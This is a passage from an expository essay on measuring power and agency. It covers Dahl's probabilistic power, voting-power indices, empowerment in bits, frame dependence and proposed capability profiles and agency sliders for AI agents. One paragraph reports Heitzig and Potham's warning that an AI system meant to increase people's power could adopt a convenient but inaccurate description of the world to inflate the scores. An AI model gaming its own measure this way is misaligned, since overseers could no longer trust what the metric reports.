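If the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 after the president appeals for an increase on television, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, the amount of the president's power over the Senate is the difference, 0.3. The amount can be negative, as when a son who might otherwise have mowed the lawn always goes swimming if his father asks him to mow it.

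Amounts of power are easy to rank when everything else is the same. But Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. Dahl thought nobody could say which had more power without being willing to treat the two relationships as comparable, because no valid method combines the scope, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale.

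Scope alone causes the same difficulty. One father can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, and another can get his son to bring him breakfast in bed. By the narrowest definition Dahl considers, one scope is larger only if it contains every response in the other and at least one more, which is inclusion again. A broader definition would count responses, but someone must first decide that a bath and a breakfast are comparable. Dahl left "power comparability" undefined and expected researchers to define it to suit the purpose of each study.

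An agent's rank can depend a great deal on which issues are compared. Dahl reports a study of 34 United States senators that ranked their influence on foreign policy and on taxes between 1946 and 1954. Of the twelve in the top group on taxes, only three were in the top group on foreign policy and six were in the bottom group. A single ranking over all bills would have hidden this difference. The study also had to treat each senator's vote as a sign of what the senator had done beforehand, so someone who guessed the winning side and joined it would look influential. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

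Two agents can have equal amounts of power over the same response but give up different things to use it. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that a measure of A's power over B should include what A gives up to acquire or use it, and what B would lose by refusing. Harsanyi called B's loss the strength of A's power. Suppose two managers can each get an employee to work on Sunday with probability 0.9. One only has to ask, and the employee would lose a year's pay by refusing. The other has to give up a week's holiday in return, and the employee would lose only the manager's good opinion by refusing. Dahl's amount could be the same for both managers, but the first has stronger power and gives up less to use it.

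Harsanyi's additions make a description of power more complete but make agents harder to rank. An agent whose power is weak but takes few resources to use doesn't include one whose power is strong but takes many. Search efficiency is the only measure in the keepers' table that counts the resources they use. If B had to crank the pump by hand for an hour, B's other scores would not change.

### Voters who share one outcome

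Researchers have quantified influence most successfully in voting. All the voters act on the same outcome, whether a proposal passes, so nobody has to weigh different kinds of outcomes against each other. But a voter's power need not be proportional to its votes. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of a council in which three parties hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and a proposal needs a simple majority. No party can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, so all three have equal power, although the largest has more than three times as many votes as the smallest.

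The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures how often a voter is decisive. The two larger parties can each vote for or against, which gives four combinations, and they disagree in two of them. The smallest party's vote changes the result only when they disagree, so its index is 2/4 = 1/2. The other two parties have the same index.

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) introduced the Shapley–Shubik index. A voter's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter turns the coalition from losing to winning. If any two of three parties form a majority, the second to join always completes it. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* suggests that completing a winning coalition might matter because the last member it needs can dictate how it shares the winnings.

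If a proposal needs 60% of the votes instead, the two smaller parties can't pass it together, and the largest party gains a veto:

| Party | Penrose–Banzhaf, majority | Shapley–Shubik, majority | Penrose–Banzhaf, 60% | Shapley–Shubik, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 37% | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 15% | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Both indices rank the largest party first, but one makes it three times as powerful as each other party and the other makes it four times as powerful. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that the indices differ because they measure different things. Penrose–Banzhaf measures influence over the result, while Shapley–Shubik was designed to measure a voter's expected share of a fixed prize. Because a share is relative, each member of a committee of three has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 whether the committee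 needs a majority or unanimity. The Penrose–Banzhaf index falls from 1/2 under majority rule to 1/4 under unanimity, because a member's vote then matters only if both others are in favour.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index assumes that every voter is equally likely to vote either way and decides independently of the others. Napel notes that, under this assumption, a voter's chance of getting the result they voted for is one half plus half the index. Each party in the majority example therefore gets its way 75% of the time, while a voter who can never change the result still gets their way half the time by luck.

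Any index that gives each voter a number ranks them all, but when votes have weights there is a better reason to trust the ranking. A winning coalition still wins if we replace one of its voters with another of at least equal weight, so the heavier voter can do everything for a coalition that the lighter one can. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) calls this relation desirability and notes that it orders all the voters in every weighted vote. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) makes the same point and argues that a reasonable index should give equal scores to voters who are equivalent by this test. Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik both follow this order, so they rank the voters in a weighted vote the same way, though they can differ on how much more power one voter has than another.

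That agreement can fail under other voting rules, even though everyone still acts on one outcome. Suppose a law needs at least two votes on a committee of three and at least five on a committee of seven. A member of one committee can't replace a member of the other, so desirability doesn't rank them. A member of the small committee is decisive if the other two members split and the large committee approves, which has a probability of 1/2 × 29/128 = 0.113. A member of the large committee is decisive if exactly four of the other six are in favour and the small committee approves, which has a probability of 15/64 × 1/2 = 0.117. The member of the large committee therefore has slightly more power by the Penrose–Banzhaf index, but the member of the small committee has more by the Shapley–Shubik index (0.111 to 0.095).

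*Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) shows that the indices can also disagree about voters in different assemblies. As with the keepers, they can disagree even when there is only one outcome to consider. The measures are guaranteed to agree only when one agent can replace the other.

### Accepting gaps or choosing weights

The most cautious response is to leave such pairs unranked, which gives a partial order, or to report several scores for each agent. A partial order ranks agents only where their abilities justify it, but it doesn't help a ministry that can afford only one keeper and must choose between A and B.

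Someone who has to choose can weight the goals. Suppose only two goals matter, "gate and lamp on" and "all three on". A's chances are 1 and 0.5, and B's are 0.81 and 0.729. B has the higher weighted average if the second goal gets more than about 45% of the weight. The ministry's staff don't need to agree on an exact figure. If the weights they give the second goal range from 50% to 80%, they all rank B first, but if the weights range from 30% to 60%, the pair stays unranked. Ranking the agents only when the whole range gives the same order seems the most useful compromise in practice, because it shows which disagreements about values affect the ranking.

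### A common currency

Money would be a convenient source of weights, since it lets economists compare the purchasing power of a farmer and a dentist even though one sells wheat and the other fills teeth. Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) explains that purchasing power was not always easy to measure. In an economy with 500,000 goods and services and no money, each would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other. People solved this by agreeing to express the value of everything in terms of one good. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as coins, but people have not agreed on how many votes a soldier is worth.

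Such an agreement would be hard to reach, because political resources are much harder to exchange than economic ones. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily convert that ability into leadership of a group of poorer countries. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), adds that a resource can even become a liability. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear weapons would be sure to lose. Baldwin suggests that when a supposedly strong country fails, it may have had the wrong resources for the task, though people often conclude that it used its resources badly.

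We could still get a complete ranking by asking what people would pay to hire each keeper, but it would depend on who was bidding. A farmer who needs water would pay more for B, and a night watchman who needs the lamp would pay more for A. If the farmer is rich and the watchman is poor, B will probably cost more, even if the lamp matters as much to the watchman as water does to the farmer.

Many of the keepers' scores are in bits, but sharing a unit doesn't make different measures comparable either. A has 2 bits of empowerment and B has 2.09 bits of attainable-goal power over exact settings, but this doesn't put B ahead by 0.09 bits. Empowerment measures how much of a choice survives in the result, while attainable-goal power measures how reliably a keeper attains a list of goals.

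### Contests can run in a circle

A contest between agents seems to avoid the need for weights, because its outcome determines who is stronger. The study of senators that Dahl describes partly used this method. It usually ranked one senator above another if the Senate passed bills more often when the first supported them and the second opposed them than when their positions were reversed.

But the results of contests don't always form a ranking. Suppose three new keepers compete for the pumping station. Each device goes to whoever pushes harder on its lever, and whoever controls more devices wins. The keepers push with these strengths:

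| | Gate | Lamp | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeper D | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Keeper E | 1 | 2 | 3 |

C beats D at the gate and the pump, D beats E at the gate and the lamp, and E beats C at the lamp and the pump. Each agent beats one opponent and loses to the other, so no order from strongest to weakest fits the results. In a knockout competition, the agent that sits out the first match always wins. If C plays D first, for example, C wins and then loses to E.

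The comparisons between senators could also have formed a circle. Suppose the first senator always beat the second on bills the third missed, the second always beat the third on bills the first missed, and the third always beat the first on bills the second missed. Each comparison would be accurate for the bills it covered, but together they would not rank the three. Dahl's original measure can't produce a circle, because it expresses every amount of power as a number, and numbers can always be ordered.

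Contests also measure the ability to prevail over someone else, which is narrower than the ability to influence outcomes. Tarsney describes a group of friends who all like mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza but would accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, because the others would go along with any suggestion. If a contest led them to insist on different toppings, at most one could get their way, so the contest would change the power it was meant to measure.

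Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, propose a measure that can cover both cooperation and conflict. They assess a player's influence by how much the outcome of a game changes when that player's preferences change. For two-player games, they show that no other measure has all the properties they want. Each of the friends should score highly, since a new favourite topping would change the order. The measure gives each player a number, so it can't rank players in a circle within a single game. But the three keepers play a different game in each match, so a keeper's number may change from one opponent to the next.

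## How the description of the world and the agent changes the score

Describing the station in more detail can also change a keeper's score, even when the keepers and the station stay the same. Suppose the lamp has a dimmer that only Keeper A knows how to use, with seven brightnesses too similar for anyone on the road to tell apart. If we record only whether the lamp is on, A can aim at four combined settings of the gate and the lamp. If we also record the brightness, the lamp has eight settings (off and the seven brightnesses), so A can aim at 2 × 8 = 16 combined settings.

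| Measure | A, brightness ignored | A, brightness recorded | B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of settings to aim at | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 2 | 4 | 1.59 |
| Attainable-goal power, every setting a goal (bits) | 1 | 3 | 2.09 |

Recording the brightness moves A ahead of B on both number of settings and attainable-goal power, although A has gained no ability that anyone cares about. A's POWER also rises, from 0.712 to 0.847, if every setting has its own random reward. Diversity measures that discount near-duplicates would help, but only after someone had judged how similar the brightnesses are.

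A finer description of the world can raise or lower an agent's optimization power. The lamp is on in half of the coarse settings but in seven-eighths of the fine ones. If the baseline counts all settings equally, the finer description lowers the score for turning both the gate and the lamp on from 2 bits to 1.19, and raises the score for turning the gate on and the lamp off from 2 bits to 4. A baseline of what would really have happened avoids this problem, because dividing an outcome into seven also divides its probability among them.

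Inclusion, the most cautious way to rank agents, also depends on the description, because Tarsney assumes a fixed, finite list of outcomes. The flawless keeper ranked above A because it could produce every distribution that A could. Once the list includes brightness, the flawless keeper can't do this, because it can't use the dimmer to make the lamp as dim as A can. A still can't control the pump, so neither agent ranks above the other. Tarsney's predictions change too. If an agent is drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, the probability that its favourite gate-and-lamp setting has the lamp on is one-half under the coarse list and seven-eighths under the fine one.

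### Rules for choosing the level of detail

If empowerment counts only what an agent can perceive, and A can't tell the brightnesses apart, A's score returns to 2 bits. Salge and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that natural selection should work against a body part whose effects its owner can't perceive, because it is inefficient. But if A buys a light meter, A's score doubles to 4 bits, although the lamp shines as before.

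*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that we can merge two starting states without changing the score if every action has the same chances of leading to each result from both. A's switches work the same way whatever the devices were doing earlier, so we can merge all of the station's starting states into one. We can't use this rule to merge the dimmer's brightnesses, because they are results.

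A second rule is to record only what someone cares about. In the model of Shah and colleagues, a "sensor" picks out the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. Irrelevant detail also accumulates faster over time. In their example of the seven toggles and four doors, the toggles' lead in empowerment grows from about 5 bits over three steps to about 83 bits over thirty. Even if a person used the toggles to signal which room they wanted, they would reveal at most 2 bits about their goal.

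This rule needs a list of goals, and whoever benefits from the score may also control the level of detail. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system designed to increase people's power could end up with a "convenient" but inaccurate description of the world. If every state counts as a goal, for example, the system could raise everyone's score by dividing states more finely, without changing what anyone can do.

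The third rule is to count every difference that physics allows. By that standard, someone stirring a cup of tea may have more influence than someone signing a treaty, because the tea contains so many molecules to rearrange. The count may even be infinite, since an object on a metre-long rail can be in infinitely many positions. Shah and colleagues add noise to their sensors partly to keep the number of bits finite. If an instrument can distinguish positions a centimetre apart, choosing among them amounts to about 6.6 bits, and each tenfold improvement in precision adds 3.3. Noise therefore limits how much detail is useful, but it doesn't determine which level of detail to use within that limit.

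### Agency relative to a frame

The description affects more than the list of outcomes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has agency at all depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They use four conditions for agency, mostly from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires such a choice:

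- Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the program's best policy can depend on which we choose.
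- Source of action: the system starts its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not start its own fall. Researchers can test for this with a causal model, but the result depends on which variables they include.
- Normativity: the system has goals. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and we could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
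- Adaptivity: the system's inputs influence its outputs. A fixed rule that gives each input its own response is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Together, the four choices make up a reference frame. A measure of power needs at least a boundary and a list of variables, because it has to separate the agent from what it affects. The problem with rocks and thermostats arises only for measures that rely on the agent's own goals, such as optimization power and the cognitive light cone.

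Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that an observer has to make them, which doesn't mean that every choice is equally good.

Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, their speed relative to the platform is 105. We have no general rule for converting power between descriptions. If we know that A has 4 bits when the description includes brightness, we can't work out that A has 2 bits without it unless we also know how the switches work.

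### Why some frames are better than others

One way to choose a frame is by how well it predicts. Abel and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we should describe a system as an agent when that description is useful. If "the lamp is on" predicts what drivers will do as well as the exact brightness does, the coarse frame loses no predictive accuracy. But if an astronomer next door has a camera that can detect the differences in brightness, A's dimmer gives A some power over the astronomer's work. The choice of frame then isn't a matter of taste, but it does depend on whose responses we want to predict.

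A frame that has predicted a system in every situation so far may not predict it in a very different one. A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, an online essay about Dennett's idea, raises this doubt and gives the example of a situation that could lead to human extinction. At the station, for instance, brightness might not affect drivers on clear nights but could in thick fog.

Another defence is that a coarse description can be the correct one when it describes something real. Philip Ball, in *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, argues that agency is a real property of organisms even though it arises from molecules and evolution, much as phase transitions are real. Water freezes however anyone describes it, although a single molecule can't freeze. However, a thermometer can show when water reaches its freezing point, and there is no comparable instrument for finding the boundary of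 an agent.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to having an outside agent draw the boundary around an agent, because another agent would then have to draw the boundary around the outside one, and so on without end. It instead looks for laws that apply specifically to agents at a coarse level of description. The regress is a problem for explaining what makes something an agent, but it is less of a problem for measurement, since an auditor can decide which offices belong to a company without anyone first drawing a boundary around the auditor.

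Tsiokos accepts that scores depend on the frame and compares systems only when all the choices match. This is a sensible minimum, and it prevents anyone from recording the brightness for keeper A but not for keeper B. But it doesn't determine which shared frame to use. Keeper A can aim at more settings than keeper B if we record the brightness for both, and at fewer if we ignore it for both.

### Where the agent ends

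Moving the boundary between the agent and the world can change which of two people is more powerful. Suppose a shopkeeper's phone runs a program that controls ten lamps, which have no switches. She gives it one of four commands (open, closed, sale or storm), and the program picks a pattern of lamps by its own rules. No pattern belongs to more than one command, so anyone who knows the rules can tell from the lamps which command she gave. Her rival across the street controls five lamps with ordinary switches.

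| How we describe the shopkeeper | Her empowerment (bits) | Her rival's (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the phone | 0 | 5 |
| With the phone as part of her surroundings | 2 | 5 |
| As a single agent together with the phone | 10 | 5 |

The second and third rows describe the same street. Abel and colleagues anticipate the reply that a new boundary picks out a different agent, and that reply seems right for power. The shopkeeper has 2 bits, and she and her phone together have 10, so it would be a mistake to report the 10 bits as hers.

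We can measure how much of someone's ability depends on help by checking how much remains when the help is withdrawn. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who has y bits of power while a robot is helping and only x bits while it is paused, so y − x bits depend on the robot. In the shopkeeper's case, the difference is all 2 bits. They suggest including a small chance of the robot breaking down in the calculation, so that a robot designed to increase people's power would avoid making them too dependent on it.

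Pumo makes a related distinction in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, an essay described in its introduction as "extremely speculative". Pumo argues that what is good for agents is more agency, and asks whether a thing adds to the world's possibilities mainly as an extension of someone else. An arm does, because it can do little once severed, so on this view its abilities belong to its owner. A person who obeys an order becomes such an extension only partly and temporarily, and can still act alone, so an employee only lends abilities to an employer.

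A company director is in a similar position to the shopkeeper. A director who chooses between four strategies and leaves the details to staff contributes 2 bits to a result that might take thousands of bits to describe. An ant colony has no director, and removing one ant usually makes little difference to what the colony does, so almost all of the influence belongs to the colony. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention ant colonies and corporate boards as examples of groups that can act as coherent agents.

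### Whether powers add up

Under Heitzig and Potham's composition axiom, one person's powers add up across tasks if the tasks don't affect each other and the person's behaviour in each is independent of the other. The axiom therefore doesn't cover someone who burns dinner because choosing a film distracts them. The 2025 version guaranteed this additivity only in the limit of full rationality.

A group's power often differs from the sum of its members' powers. The two neighbours who share a hall lamp each have 1 bit while the other does nothing, but together they also have only 1 bit. If a vault opens only when two bank officers turn their keys at the same time, neither can open it while the other stays at home, so each has 0 bits, though together they have 1 bit.

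Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could measure a group's power by the goals its members could attain together. The total they actually use for a population is different:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is each person's power in bits and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0 bits. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, the total is −0.32. With ξ at 2, if one person loses their only bit, no gain by three others who started with 1 bit each can make up for it. The formula expresses a view about how an AI system should share power among people, and it would be misleading as a measure of what a group can do.

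Pumo makes a more radical claim against adding powers. Suppose someone took a human body apart and kept each cell alive in its own box, with all the choices a cell can handle. Pumo argues that even infinitely many boxes could not reach the states of the world that are open to one human, and that adding boxes would increase their total agency but always leave it below a plant's. If each cell has 1 bit of control over its box, simple addition instead gives forty cells 40 bits, enough to choose one of about a trillion patterns.

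The two results use different lists of outcomes. Enough boxes will outscore any human if the list contains everything that happens inside them, but any number of boxes will score 0 if it contains only outcomes such as a finished bridge. Pumo is right that boxed cells will never build a bridge, but offers no measure on which their total agency would approach a limit below that of a plant.

Connecting the cells can still affect what they achieve inside the boxes. Suppose each of ten cells can turn its box red or blue, and the goal is for all ten to match. If the cells choose at random, they succeed on average once in 512 tries, but a signal that reaches them all can make success certain. The composition axiom doesn't cover this goal, because the goal can't be split into a separate one for each box.

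### Profiles instead of a single score

When abilities are too different to add up, researchers can report them separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each AI agent a profile with four ratings from 0 to 5. The principal in their scheme is usually the person or group that directs the agent:

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Can only observe | No goal | No tasks |
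| 1 | One automated task | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Intermediate impact in a simulation, or minor impact through people | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Comprehensive impact in a simulation, intermediate through people, or minor in the physical world | Several subgoals, pursued directly | Several different domains |
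| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Comprehensive impact through people, or intermediate in the physical world | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Comprehensive impact in the physical world | Goals of its own making, and vague instructions | All human cognitive tasks |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, is rated as an agent with tools such as control of a web browser. It gets 3 for autonomy because it can carry out long series of actions without direct supervision, and 3 for efficacy because it acts mostly through people but can also operate computers. It gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality.

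The older ChatGPT-3.5, which could only reply to messages, gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, so Claude ranks at least as high on every scale. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2, so neither it nor Claude ranks above the other overall. Adding the ratings would put the car ahead by 14 to 13, but counting generality three times would put Claude ahead by 19 to 18.

A profile can help people choose safeguards even if it can't settle which agent is more powerful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent with an autonomy level of 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

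The ratings still depend on the frame. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment, on a scale from 0 to 1, could measure an agent's impact, with "intermediate" impact starting at 0.33 and "comprehensive" at 0.67. If we divide Keeper A's 2 bits by the 3 bits of complete control over the station, A scores 0.667, just short of comprehensive. If we also record the brightness, A has 4 of a possible 5 bits and scores 0.8, which is comprehensive.

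An agent's profile also depends on the choice of scales. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) rates a cleaning robot as intermediate in autonomy and in "temporal coherence", because it stores maps, its cleaning history and the location of its charging station. The robot's lowest rating is for learning, because its performance doesn't improve with experience. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for either, so two robots that differ only in memory or learning could easily have the same profile.

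Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and limiting agency inside the language model itself. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from task to task.
- Independent operation: how far it can proceed without human oversight, for example by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
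- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approaches fail.

Each dimension would have a slider from −1 to 1. Researchers would train a simple detector, called a probe, to measure the dimension from the model's internal activity. A second probe would supply a direction in which to shift that activity until the measurement matched the slider. Regulators could require tests before release, set limits for particular industries and ban systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings.

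For a model like Claude with tools, the settings would depend on the job. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure could have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, while a research assistant might benefit from more independence. They acknowledge that the approach still needs testing. One difficulty is that each unit on the slider is one standard deviation of the probe's readings, so if one model's readings vary twice as much as another's, the same setting shifts them twice as far.

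Like measures of goal-directedness, the sliders don't measure power. Lowering all three might make an agent at a dam more likely to ask before opening a floodgate, but the agent would still control the floodgates, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale would reflect that control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when a change to an agent makes it a different agent that needs a new profile. They note that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its efficacy. That increase depends on treating all the conversations as the work of one agent, because each conversation has no more influence than before.
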